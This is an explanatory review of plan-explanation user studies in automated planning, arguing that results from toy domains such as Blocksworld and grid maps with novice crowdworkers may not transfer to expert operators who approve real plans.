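# Toy planning domains and novice participants: how far plan explanation studies apply to expert operators

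## Plan explanations and how they are tested

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, software called a planner chooses and orders actions to reach stated goals from a known starting situation. Some planners can also explain their plans, and researchers have tested whether the explanations help people. Most of those experiments used small artificial problems and participants with no training in the work. The results may not hold for operators, whose job is to approve, correct or supervise what a planner or automated system produces.

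How plan explanations are tested matters because people often have to approve a plan before it is carried out, whether it is a schedule drawn up by software, a route chosen by a vehicle planner or a sequence of steps proposed by a software agent. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point to the growing use of AI decision support in health and criminal justice. They also cite early versions of Tesla's driving assistant, whose design seemed to assume that drivers could become fully alert at once and take over. An explanation that works for a student with a puzzle may not help a person in that position.

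### What a planner takes in and gives out

Planning researchers separate the domain, the set of rules and actions, from the instance, one starting situation with its goals. The most familiar teaching domain is Blocksworld, which has a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. It is a toy domain, meaning a small artificial one whose rules a newcomer can learn in minutes (three blocks can stand in only 13 arrangements).

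Sreedharan and colleagues write a planning model as a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is the set of facts that can be true or false, A the set of actions, I the initial state, G the goal and C the cost of each action. A state s is the set of facts true at some moment. Each action a has a set of preconditions, pre(a), and two sets of effects, the facts it makes true, adds(a), and the facts it makes false, dels(a). The action can run in s only when all its preconditions are true, or pre(a) ⊆ s, and running it gives the new state (s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a). A valid plan is a sequence of actions that can run in order from I and ends in a state where G holds. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal if no valid plan costs less.

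Blocksworld has four actions. The versions below follow *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), a set of test problems about reasoning over actions. A block is "clear" when nothing stands on it.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up x | x is on the table; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x | x is on the table; x is clear; hand is empty |
| Put down x | hand holds x | x is on the table; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x |
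| Stack x on y | hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x; y is clear |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty |

Take an instance with three blocks. The red block is on the table with the yellow block on top of it, the blue block is on the table by itself, and the hand is empty. The goal has two parts: red on blue, and blue on yellow. A planner given this input returns:

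1. Unstack yellow from red. (Red is now clear.)
2. Put down yellow.
3. Pick up blue.
4. Stack blue on yellow. (The second part of the goal now holds.)
5. Pick up red.
6. Stack red on blue. (Both parts hold.)

If every action costs 1, the plan costs 6. No shorter plan works, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

A plan explanation is information about why a plan is as it is, why the planner did not choose an alternative, or why no plan exists. Three types recur in the research, and the same planning problem can illustrate all three.

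A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this plan rather than that one?", usually by comparing the two. For example, someone might ask why the plan does not put the red block on the blue block as soon as the red one is free. If it did, the hand would have to take the red block off again to reach the blue one, and the plan would need ten actions instead of six.

Model reconciliation means explaining a plan by telling the person where the planner's model of the problem differs from theirs. For example, a supervisor who last saw the yellow block on the table would see no reason for steps 1 and 2 and would think four actions were enough. The explanation is "yellow is on top of red". Once the supervisor accepts it, the six-action plan is the best one in their model too.

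A plan-property dependency is a fact of the form "no plan that satisfies p also satisfies q". For example, if a yellow block sits on a red one, no plan that leaves yellow in place can put red on blue, because the hand cannot lift red from under yellow. The dependency covers all possible plans, so it is useful to someone deciding which goals to drop.

The types overlap somewhat. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat model reconciliation as contrastive, on the grounds that a plan that is optimal in the person's corrected model is at least as good as every alternative.

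### A typical user study, step by step

The same paper reports an early experiment on explanations of this kind. The experiment is a good example, partly because it omits one of the usual steps.

Researchers testing plan explanations first choose a domain. Chakraborti and colleagues used a search-and-rescue task in which a robot works inside a damaged building while a human commander directs it from outside. The commander's map predates the disaster. Rubble may since have closed some paths and collapsed walls may have opened others, so a correct route can look wrong to the commander. The study used a screen that imitated a robot's interface, with no actual robot.

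Researchers next recruit participants. This experiment had 27, who reported ages from 19 to 31. Each received $10 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their score. The team recruited participants for a companion experiment through an email to a department's students. Other researchers recruit online, mainly because it is fast and cheap.

The participants then have to learn the rules, which in a toy domain takes a page of text and an example or two. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave 50 people a written description of Blocksworld and one worked example, then asked each for a plan for a new instance. Thirty-nine produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal, although participants had not been asked for optimal plans. So the teaching mostly works, at least for instances of three to five blocks.

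After that come the plans, with or without explanations. Each participant in the rescue experiment saw 12 maps. On each one they could request the robot's plan and then, for a small price in points, an explanation in the form of corrections to their own map. The explanations came in three sizes, which the software assigned at random:

- every difference between the two maps;
- only the differences that bear on actions in the plan;
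- the smallest set of differences that makes the plan optimal on the participant's corrected map.

With the middle option, the participant can always see that the plan will work, but not necessarily that it is the best available. On some maps, participants could instead get a plan chosen to look sensible on the old map, or a compromise between that plan and the robot's best one.

Researchers measure participants' choices, ratings or both. In this study, participants had to judge whether the plan was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one, 5 for an explanation and nothing for passing. The instructions also stated a penalty of 400 points for accepting a plan that could not be carried out, though the set contained no such plan. At the end, participants rated on five-point scales how helpful and clear the explanations were and how far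 they trusted the robot.

The final step is to compare groups. Chakraborti and colleagues found that participants who asked for an explanation mostly judged the plan correctly, whichever size of explanation they received, and that most of them called the explanations helpful. But every group had access to explanations, so we don't know how many participants would have judged correctly without them. For two of the three explanation sizes, the correct answer was always "optimal", so a participant who had simply come to trust the robot would have scored as well as one who had followed the reasoning. The result is consistent with the paper's claim that people can understand explanations of this form, but it doesn't show whether participants understood the explanations or just agreed with the robot.

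A study with a proper comparison is not hard to design in a toy domain. In a second experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues had 49 people solve Blocksworld instances alone and 48 solve them with plans suggested by the language model GPT-4. The experiment tested suggested plans rather than explanations, but the same comparison would work for explanations. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, time taken or reported mental workload (p = 0.22, 0.92 and 0.52). Because some suggestions were wrong, the researchers could also count how many people were misled by them. Three of the 48 were, and two of those three submitted the faulty plan as their own.

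### The step from participant to operator

Even a well-run study of this sort shows only that its participants made better choices with a particular explanation, on one problem and in one session. Applying the result to operators requires assuming that the explanation would have the same effect when they judge real plans. Random assignment makes the comparison within the study fair, but it does not justify that assumption.

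External validity is the extent to which a finding holds for people, treatments, outcomes and settings other than those studied. The rescue experiment shows how a finding can fail to generalize across each of these separately.

The most obvious difference is in the *people*, who were young adults paid $10 rather than incident commanders. The *treatments* differ too, because a few corrections to a simple map are not the same as an explanation of a plan with hundreds of interacting constraints, even if one algorithm generated both. The *outcomes* were judgements of "optimal" or "workable" under a points scheme, which stand in for what an employer cares about, namely whether the commander stops a bad plan and lets a good one through. The scheme also shapes behaviour. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was already optimal on their own map, which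 Chakraborti and colleagues attribute to the caution that their scoring rewarded. Finally, the *settings* differ in circumstances such as playing a short game with no casualties rather than working a long shift with several other duties.

Results from an unrepresentative sample can still apply to operators if the explanation helps everyone equally. They may not apply if the effect depends on something that differs between participants and operators, and expertise is an obvious candidate. If a study includes some people with relevant experience, researchers can check whether the effect varies with experience and reweight the results accordingly. Without any such participants, statistical adjustment cannot correct for the difference, and researchers can only argue, without data from the study, that the results extend to operators.

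How much argument it takes to apply novice results to expert operators depends on the claim. A claim that an effect has the same direction in experts is much easier to defend than a claim that it has the same size. The direction may be enough to test a theory about explanations, but deciding whether an explanation feature is worth its cost requires the size to carry over.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

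Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed a classification of tests that researchers still use to describe how close a study comes to its intended users. They wrote about machine learning, but their scheme also applies fairly easily to planning.

Application-grounded tests have domain experts do the real task, or a simpler or partial version of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of doctors making diagnoses, and say such a test should include human-written explanations as a baseline. Human-grounded tests use a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, so lay people can take part. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict what the system will do, or say what would have to change for it to do something else. Functionally-grounded tests involve no people. The researcher measures a formal proxy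 for quality, such as the explanation's length, and relies on earlier human studies to show that the proxy is valid.

The rescue experiment is human-grounded, a type of test that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend for general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. They also say that the claim should match the type of test, so a claim about rescue commanders calls for rescue commanders or at least a closely related task. They list what makes a simplified task close enough as an open problem. They suggest that the user's expertise and the time available, among other factors, might matter, and that experts may prefer larger and more sophisticated explanations than novices would. Their paper offers these as hypotheses and presents no data to support them.

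Studies that test experts on a simplified task still count as application-grounded, so the label establishes that the participants were experts, but not necessarily that the treatments and settings were realistic. A spacecraft controller working through a toy problem provides better evidence about controllers than a student does, though the task is still simpler than real operations.

### How many papers test with people

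Many papers on explainable AI do not reach even the human-grounded level. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, an index of academic publications. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 used terms that suggested tests with people. They read those 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 included some kind of human study, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

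The 0.7% figure is probably too low, perhaps by a lot. The search looked only at titles and abstracts, and a paper passed the second filter only if "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract would not have qualified by mentioning a "user study", the usual name for this work. The first filter would also have missed the rescue experiment, whose title and abstract contain none of the required phrases about explainable or interpretable AI. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Yet they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested with users, still a minority.

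Reports of the existing tests often leave out details an operator's employer would want. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many relied on college students, and some had only two or three domain experts. Suh and colleagues often could not find out what expertise the participants had or whether they knew the papers' authors.

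## What Blocksworld, grid maps and household tasks leave out

### Why size does not make a toy

Blocksworld looks small, but the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with each extra block. To count them for n blocks, write the blocks in a row in any order, which gives n! rows, and cut the row into k towers, which means choosing k − 1 of the n − 1 gaps. The order of the towers on the table doesn't matter, so divide by k!. Adding up over every possible number of towers gives:

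arrangements = Σ (n! / k!) × C(n − 1, k − 1), for k from 1 to n

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The sum is 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 for three blocks and almost 59 million for ten.

A simple method solves every Blocksworld instance by moving all the blocks to the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. With n blocks, each half takes at most n − 1 moves, because at least one block starts on the table and at least one ends there. The whole plan therefore takes at most 2(n − 1) moves, with two actions per move.

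| Blocks | Arrangements | Most moves the method needs | Most preconditions to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 13 | 4 | 18 |
| 4 | 73 | 6 | 27 |
| 5 | 501 | 8 | 36 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 18 | 81 |

The last column matters most for explanations. A person can check a plan by following it step by step, with real blocks if necessary, and checking each action's preconditions before taking it. Unstacking a block and putting it down involves four preconditions, while picking it up and stacking it involves five. Making 81 yes-or-no checks would be tedious but would require no training or computer.

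Judging whether a Blocksworld plan is the shortest possible is hard, because finding the shortest plan is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method stays fast on every large instance. Finding a plan close to the shortest is easy. Slaney and Thiebaux, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, analysed methods that handle ten thousand blocks in a second and never produce a plan more than twice as long as the shortest. These methods leave alone any block that is already in its final place, along with everything beneath it. They move every other block at most twice, and any plan has to move each of those blocks at least once.

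A ten-block Blocksworld instance is a toy, even with 59 million arrangements, because the participant has all the information the planner has. The written rules describe the blocks completely, so a plan that works on paper also works with real blocks. Anyone who has read the rules can find a plan and check it with enough patience, so an explanation only saves them effort. An operator usually can't do this with a real plan, and needs the explanation for things they could not work out alone. A 10-by-10 grid map, where a robot has at most 100 possible positions, is a toy for the same reason as Blocksworld.

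### What real planning adds

In Blocksworld, actions happen one at a time and extra steps always make a plan worse. When actions have durations and can overlap, an extra action may not delay the finish, because the finishing time depends only on the longest chain of actions that have to wait for each other. A useful explanation has to identify that chain, and people easily pick the wrong one.

In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) gave four small planning problems to 20 crowdworkers, who were recruited and paid through the online platform Prolific. Participants saw the best plan for each problem, then a constraint that made the plan slower or impossible, and had to explain the difference in their own words. In one problem, a satellite had two imaging instruments and the constraint meant using both. Many participants blamed the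 delay on switching on, calibrating and switching off the extra instrument, but those steps could run alongside other actions, so they caused no delay. By a tally of the researchers' coding, 27 of the 42 reasons participants gave for this delay were irrelevant.

Deadlines complicate matters further, as another of the four problems shows. A driver has to deliver meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer, and unrefrigerated meat spoils after 21 minutes. A refrigerated truck can visit the grocer first, for 25 minutes of driving. A small unrefrigerated truck has to take the meat first, over a bridge, for 35 minutes. A large unrefrigerated truck is too heavy for the bridge, so no plan exists. Sixteen of the 20 participants mentioned the weight limit when they explained this last case. It is only part of the answer, since without the limit the large truck would still need 35 minutes. The researchers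 tested each reason in this way, by deleting the fact from the planning model and solving the problem again:

share of the difference explained = 1 − (gap between the two plans after deletion / gap before)

The weight limit scores less than 1. The lack of refrigeration scores exactly 1, because a large truck that kept meat cold could take the 25-minute route.

When activities draw on the same resources, the reasons for a decision are spread across the whole plan. Blocksworld has one shared resource, the hand, and it is free again after every move. Battery charge and crew hours are used up over days, so an activity on Monday can rule out another on Thursday. The scheduler for NASA's Mars 2020 rover, for example, has to fit activities within limited power. An operator who asks why an activity isn't scheduled for noon may need to hear about three other activities.

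Contrastive explanations can still handle such a question, but comparing the original plan with the alternative may produce a long list of differences, most of them knock-on effects. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, built software that answers a "why not B?" question by adding B as a constraint, planning again and showing the two plans side by side. Even with a single warehouse plan, some participants wanted the logic behind each choice as well as a list of what had changed. The researchers suggest tracing which actions supply the conditions for others, and hiding what the two plans share.

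When outcomes are uncertain, a plan has some probability of success instead of being simply valid or invalid. The planner often produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the robot might end up in. An explanation then has to include the odds and what the robot will do if a step fails. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) does build chance into its grid maps, using a standard model called a Markov decision process (MDP). In its worked example, each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. Each step therefore takes 1/0.9, or about 1.11, attempts on average. A six-step route takes an average of 6.67 attempts and a nine-step route takes 10, so the shorter route is still better.

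The participants' explanations needed no probabilities. A typical one was "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route." If a failed move could damage the robot, the best route might depend on the odds of failure, and an operator would have to decide how much risk to accept.

Real planners also receive more requests than they can satisfy. In Blocksworld every valid plan achieves the whole goal, but on an oversubscribed schedule someone has to decide what to give up, and the best plan depends on whose preferences count. The explanation has to describe the trade-offs, either as dependencies between plan properties or, as *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* proposes, in terms of the user's own concerns.

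Preferences are hard to reproduce with lay participants. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) describes a tool for exploring trade-offs between preferences and a small preliminary test of it. The researchers point out that in many fields only experts have real preferences about plans, and experts are very difficult to recruit. They therefore invented preferences for their participants, giving each possible plan property a score and rewarding a high total. They acknowledge that this contradicts their starting assumption that users can't express their preferences as a score. It also means that participants can find a correct answer by adding up scores, instead of having to judge which plan is better.

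The planner's model of the problem may also be wrong. Research on model reconciliation mostly assumes that the planner is right and the person is mistaken. In the search-and-rescue experiment by Chakraborti and colleagues, the robot always had the true map. In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2022) falsely told some participants that planes could fly from any location, when the planner's model allowed flights only between hubs, and gave others the wrong location for a package. The explanation then corrected the error, so the right response was always to accept the explanation.

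An operator may know that a corridor is blocked when the planner's map shows it as clear. The explanation "the corridor is clear" is then useful only if it prompts the operator to object, and it would do harm if it persuaded the operator to adopt the planner's model. Including where the information came from and how old it is would help.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues mention a real planner used to automate drilling. During early development, users mostly asked how the model worked, so that they could check it. They tended to ask about particular actions only after they had come to trust the model. The researchers' first study begins at that later stage. They showed 15 people plans in three scenarios, on the premise that the participants knew the model well, and collected their questions. Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why" and about nine in ten were contrastive. People who are still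 deciding whether to trust the model may well ask different kinds of questions.

Some plans are too long to check by eye. An explanation of a plan with thousands of steps has to leave most of them out, and the reader has to trust the selection. Chen and colleagues select steps by how much the choice of action matters. In their example, the robot at grid 10 has an expected distance of 5.67 if it tries to go east and 9.67 if it tries to go south. The difference of 4 exceeds a set threshold, so the explanation covers that step. It skips steps where the alternatives are about equally good.

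More participants preferred the full list of steps (57.7%) than the selective one (26.3%). They also rated their understanding and trust lower with the selective list, though they spent less time on it. The full list for the example map was seven short sentences, so few people would need it shortened. Chen and colleagues call it "safe to project" that selection will matter more in models with millions of states, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

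In a companion experiment by Chakraborti and colleagues, participants played the robot and explained its route to a teammate with an outdated map. Twelve of them only had to show that the plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly corrected every difference on the map. Another ten also had to keep the information to a minimum, and they mostly gave the smallest set of corrections that was enough. The researchers suggest that the first group gave everything because there were few differences and nobody was in a hurry. The preference for complete explanations in both experiments may therefore just reflect how small the problems were.

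On long problems, a planner may produce a plan without establishing whether it is the best one. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues tested their software on four domains from an international planning competition, including one about scheduling a crew on the International Space Station. A program generated the questions at random, and no people took part. On many of the harder problems, replanning with the constraint from a question produced a better plan than the original. In such domains, a plan often can't be justified as optimal, and an operator who asks "why not B?" may be right to want B.

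### What the toy-domain studies measured

The main studies differ in what they asked participants to do, as well as in their domains.

| Study | Planning problem | Participants | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chakraborti and colleagues, second experiment | Robot's route through a building, shown on an outdated map | 27, aged 19 to 31 | Judging plans optimal or merely workable; ratings | Most who asked for an explanation judged correctly |
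| Chen and colleagues | Routes on three 10-by-10 grid maps | 100 from Mechanical Turk | Self-rated understanding and trust | Giving the shortest route as the reason raised both; leaving out steps lowered both |
| Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, second study | One warehouse plan | 20 volunteers in two groups of 10 | Self-rated satisfaction | Median of 4 out of 5 with differences highlighted, 3 without |
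| Kumar and colleagues | One package, two cities, two trucks and two planes | 200 from Prolific, 170 analysed | Seven quiz questions; correcting a plan | 5.40 right with pictures, 4.76 with text; 70.1% and 62.7% corrected the plan |
| Krarup, Coles and colleagues | Four small tasks: delivery, satellite, building, rover | 20 from Prolific | Content of explanations that participants wrote | 123 of 160 gave a cause |

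Two of these studies relied mainly on self-reports. Chen and colleagues did not check whether people who felt they understood a route could spot a bad one. Their statistical test also treats 2,100 ratings as independent, although 100 participants gave 21 each, so the results are less certain than the tiny p-values suggest. The warehouse study probably has the same problem, because its reported p-value is about 0.0000001, while its reported test statistic would give something closer to 0.00003 in a comparison of 20 people. The difference in satisfaction may be real, but this part of the study measured only satisfaction. Participants used the software until they felt they understood the plan, which took 24 minutes on average with highlighting and 21 without.

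Kumar and colleagues come closer to testing what an operator needs, since they asked participants to use the explanation. Each participant made a plan with the faulty information, received the correction as text or as text with pictures, answered a seven-question quiz and then tried to fix the plan. The pictures helped with the quiz (p = 0.02), but the difference in corrected plans could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). Eleven people got at least six questions right and still failed to fix their plan. The researchers attribute this to slips and conclude that the quiz is the better measure of understanding. For an employer, the corrected plan is surely the more important result.

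The researchers also report that the benefit was larger among participants with a background in computer science, and take this as a sign that the pictures are useful for experienced users, though such a background is a different kind of experience from years of moving freight. In that subgroup, 80.0% corrected the plan with pictures and 58.5% with text. From their figures, the rates among everyone else work out to 64.9% with pictures and 66.7% with text, so the pictures showed no benefit there. The subgroups are small (between 30 and 57 people each), so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an explanation's effect can depend on a person's background even in a problem with one package.

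The 170 participants in the analysis were also a selected group. Kumar and colleagues dropped 30 people who had failed to make a valid first plan or had missed both attention checks. The first rule was reasonable because a valid plan was the only evidence that a participant held the faulty model. The researchers accept that this rule may bias the study towards people who can plan, and they suspect that a button for testing the first plan let some people pass by trial and error.

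Later accounts of the search-and-rescue experiment claim slightly more than it can support. Sreedharan and colleagues summarise it as showing that most participants could identify both the validity and the optimality of plans. Every plan in the set was valid, so the experiment couldn't test whether participants could identify validity. Most participants also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the session. The robot was never wrong, so their growing trust was justified, but the experiment didn't show how they would have reacted to a mistake.

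The study by Krarup, Coles and colleagues differs in that participants gave explanations instead of receiving them. It shows how people explain plans, which may differ from how they would like software to explain them. About 60% of the reasons participants gave fully accounted for the difference between the plans. The researchers recommend that explanations be minimal, although 80 of the 151 explanations they could code contained more than one reason. A companion paper, *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2026), already uses properties from this research to guide software that generates explanations. The way lay participants explain plans for small problems is therefore starting to shape what planners offer everyone, including experts who may reason differently.

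### Everyday tasks as a partial remedy

Researchers can avoid the artificiality of blocks and grids by using tasks that everyone knows, such as cooking, tidying a room or booking a trip. Participants already know the rules, along with things that no instruction sheet would include. They can tell that paying for a flight before checking the date is a bad plan, even if every step is possible. They may also have real preferences. In this sense lay people are domain experts, and researchers can test whether they notice when the planner's model is wrong.

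*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) examined how users' involvement in planning and execution affected their trust and the results when they worked with agents built on large language models. The study had 248 participants and six tasks with different levels of risk, including booking flights and making credit card payments. For each task, the agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users took part in the execution where necessary, but users easily misplaced their trust when a plan merely looked plausible.

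This last finding matters for operators because the participants already knew what buying a ticket involves, and that familiarity was evidently not enough to protect them from a plausible plan. Operators might still be misled less often, since they usually know their domain from training and from having seen plans fail, and they have to answer for the outcome. Most people have booked a flight, but few do it repeatedly as a job. The simulation also involved no real money.

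Everyday tasks supply only some of what toy domains lack. Participants can draw on outside knowledge, which gives them a chance to catch mistakes in the planner's model. But booking a ticket takes few steps, and hardly any of them compete for a shared resource. A participant can still read the whole plan in a minute and check each line against common sense. In that respect, the plan is closer to a Blocksworld plan than to a week of crew schedules.

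### The case for toy domains

Researchers still have good reasons to use toy domains. Slaney and Thiébaux admit in *Blocks World* that the domain has "little direct practical significance", and add that it has been by far the most common example in the planning literature since the 1960s. They argue that artificial domains provide a basis for mathematical theorems and systematic experiments. They wrote one program that draws random Blocksworld arrangements, each with equal probability, and another that finds optimal plans. In *Blocks World revisited* (2001), they also worked out how hard and easy instances are distributed.

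The greatest advantage of toy domains for a study with people is that the correct answer is known. Researchers need that answer to pay participants for correct judgements. In a real operation, specialists may disagree about the best plan, and once one plan has run, nobody finds out how the others would have gone. Toy domains also let researchers set the difficulty in advance, by adding a block or an obstacle. A larger crowdworker study of plan-property dependencies tuned the tasks in its three domains.

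Toy domains also make it possible to isolate one mechanism. Kumar and colleagues could change a single rule and know exactly what their participants had wrong. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, went further in a Blocksworld test without people. They identified four features of a robot that a person might misunderstand, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models of the robot. They then calculated how a rational observer's belief in each model would change over ten problems, and repeated the calculation with up to 40% of noise in the observations. Nobody could list every model that a working operator might have of a real system. (For their experiment with people, Hanni and Zhang switched to a taxi domain.)

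One advantage usually claimed for toy domains is that two laboratories can run the same problem and compare results. Research on plan explanations has made little use of this so far. The five studies in the table all used different problems, and no two shared a main measure, so it would be hard to tell from them whether highlighting the differences between two plans helps more than drawing pictures.

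These advantages best support conclusions about what people can do with an explanation when little else interferes. For example, pictures can help people understand a correction to a planning rule. That would have been hard to establish with operators, because they bring their own models, which experimenters don't know. It is useful to know before taking up operators' time with a test.

A failure in a toy domain is harder to interpret. The participants who disliked Chen and colleagues' selective explanations could see their whole route at a glance, so they did not need any steps left out. The same explanations might do well on a plan with ten thousand steps. A toy domain cannot fairly test an explanation meant to handle something the domain leaves out.

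Findings about mistakes in reasoning probably carry over better to larger problems, at least for untrained people. The participants who blamed the satellite's delay on the wrong steps were working on a tiny problem and had diagrams to help them. A longer schedule with more overlapping actions would hardly make the error less likely. People who build schedules for a living may have learnt to avoid it, but a study of lay participants can't show whether they have.

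The size of the benefit from explanations is the finding least likely to carry over to expert operators. Participants in a toy domain could check the plan themselves, given time, so these studies measure how much an explanation helps people who can do that. For an operator who can't, a good explanation might help far more, and a misleading one might do far more damage.

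## Crowdworkers as stand-ins for operators

Three of the five studies in the table above recruited their participants through Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. Those participants would still not have been operators if the planning problem had been more realistic. How well they can stand in for operators depends on how researchers recruit them, which ones they keep in the study and what they pay them to do.

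### Why researchers recruit online

Online recruitment is fast and cheap, and it doesn't depend on scarce experts. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, write that the ideal study would use professionals who face difficult trade-offs in their work. One of their planning problems involved a Mars rover, and they say NASA employees would have been the perfect participants. Administrative obstacles ruled that out, even though one of the five authors worked at NASA.

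Explanations of this kind are also still used mostly in research. Eifler and colleagues describe professional use as a goal. A mission planner in their study would have known a lot about missions but been as new to the explanation tool as anyone else.

For *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues paid 70 people on Prolific $12 an hour plus a $0.50 bonus. The median session took 21 minutes, so the whole sample cost roughly $330 before the platform's fee.

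Crowdworkers are cheap to recruit in large numbers, and some research questions require large samples. Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 70%, and each person gives one answer. Researchers need about 350 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, and few employers could spare 700 operators.

### Practised participants with no training in the work

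The robot navigation study in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* had unusually strict entry requirements. The researchers recruited 106 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada. Each had completed over 50,000 tasks on the platform and passed a qualification test for the study, and task setters had accepted over 97% of each worker's answers.

Even at one minute per task, 50,000 tasks take more than 800 hours, so these people had a lot of practice at reading instructions and doing what strangers online wanted. The researchers did not require any experience with robots, and they describe their criteria as the standard ones for finding legitimate participants. Rejecting plausible but bad plans is a large part of an operator's job, and an approval rate does not show whether a person would do that.

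The qualification test probably changed the sample more. It checked that people could use a list of prices to evaluate a plan, so the results come from people who had already learned the rules of the task.

Valmeekam and colleagues collected their Blocksworld baseline without such a test. They paid Prolific participants $8.12 an hour, plus a $1 bonus for a valid plan, and recommended pen and paper. Even so, 11 of the 50 participants failed to produce a valid plan, a success rate of 78% (95% confidence interval about 65% to 87%).

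If a fifth of a sample has not fully understood the rules, an explanation can help by teaching those rules. That would count as a benefit in the study, but operators would not get it because they already know the rules of their work. When Eifler and colleagues asked their control group what questions they would have liked to ask, the most common kind was about the rules, such as whether a truck could go back the way it came.

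### The robot navigation experiment

Each participant had to imagine sending a robot to deliver a package in a building. The route affected travel time, the expected number of collisions, and how far the robot intruded on private areas. Participants received a "cost profile" that put a price on each, such as $1 per second of travel. They then saw the robot's proposed route on a map and had to decide whether it was the best available at those prices.

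In about half of the cases, the robot had planned with the participant's cost profile, so its route was the best. In the rest, it had planned with different priorities, and a better route existed. The researchers wrote 16 cost profiles with three maps each, making 48 questions, and each participant answered three.

The control group saw the robot's route and its estimated time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other group also saw contrastive explanations, which presented one to three alternative routes. Each alternative was better than the robot's route in one respect and worse in another. The explanation gave the size of both differences and ended by stating that the robot rejected the alternative because the gain was not worth the loss.

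After excluding seven people, the researchers had 49 in the control group and 50 in the explanation group. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The paper also puts this as participants being 3.8 times "more likely to be correct", which overstates it. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they can grow much faster than the chance of being right. Converting the coefficients of the paper's statistical model into probabilities, for a typical participant and question, gives:

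| Robot's route | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best at the participant's prices | 68% | 89% |
| Not the best | 44% | 75% |

These are still large improvements, and the bottom row is more important for oversight. Without explanations, participants did slightly worse than a coin toss at recognising that a better route existed. They were hardly aware of this, as their confidence was about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 whether or not the robot's route was the best. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points, which is reasonable given how much accuracy improved.

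The explanations helped at least partly by doing some of the task for participants. In one of the paper's examples, the alternative route is five minutes shorter but has 0.4 more expected collisions. At $1 per second, it saves $300. If a collision costs $500, the extra risk comes to $200, so the alternative is better and the participant should answer "no". If a collision costs $1,000, the extra risk comes to $400, and the robot was right to reject the alternative. Participants in the explanation group could do this sum with a calculator, while the control group first had to find the alternative on the map.

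Help with finding alternatives is useful because finding them is hard for anyone. But the researchers wanted to measure whether participants understood the robot's reasoning better, and the experiment doesn't establish that they did.

### Preferences on loan

Crowdworkers have no preferences of their own about the mission, so preferences had to come from the cost profile. Eifler and colleagues likewise assigned a fixed value to each plan property and paid a bonus for a high total value.

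One drawback of assigned preferences is that they can't change. Eifler and colleagues describe helping people re-evaluate what they want as a reason to explain trade-offs. For example, an operator may insist on an early photograph of a crater until an explanation shows that it would rule out four other observations. A participant told that the photograph is worth five points has no reason to reconsider. The study therefore can't measure whether explanations help people settle their priorities, and it may understate how useful explanations are to operators.

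A bonus also determines which mistakes matter to participants. In the Blocksworld baseline, a participant who submitted an invalid plan lost the chance to earn a dollar bonus. In real operations, approving a faulty plan may destroy equipment, while rejecting a sound one may only waste an afternoon, so an operator might demand far more evidence before approving a plan. Most bonuses in these studies are too small and too simple to reproduce that caution, although researchers could at least deduct more for approving a faulty plan than for rejecting a sound one.

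### Dropping people who never open the explanation

Participants with access to an explanation don't always look at it. Dropping those who don't, on the grounds that an unopened explanation can't have had any effect, makes the explanation group less comparable to the control group. The control group contains the same sort of people, but researchers can't identify them because they had no explanation to ignore. Eifler and colleagues dropped 11 of the 50 people in their explanation group for not looking at the explanation.

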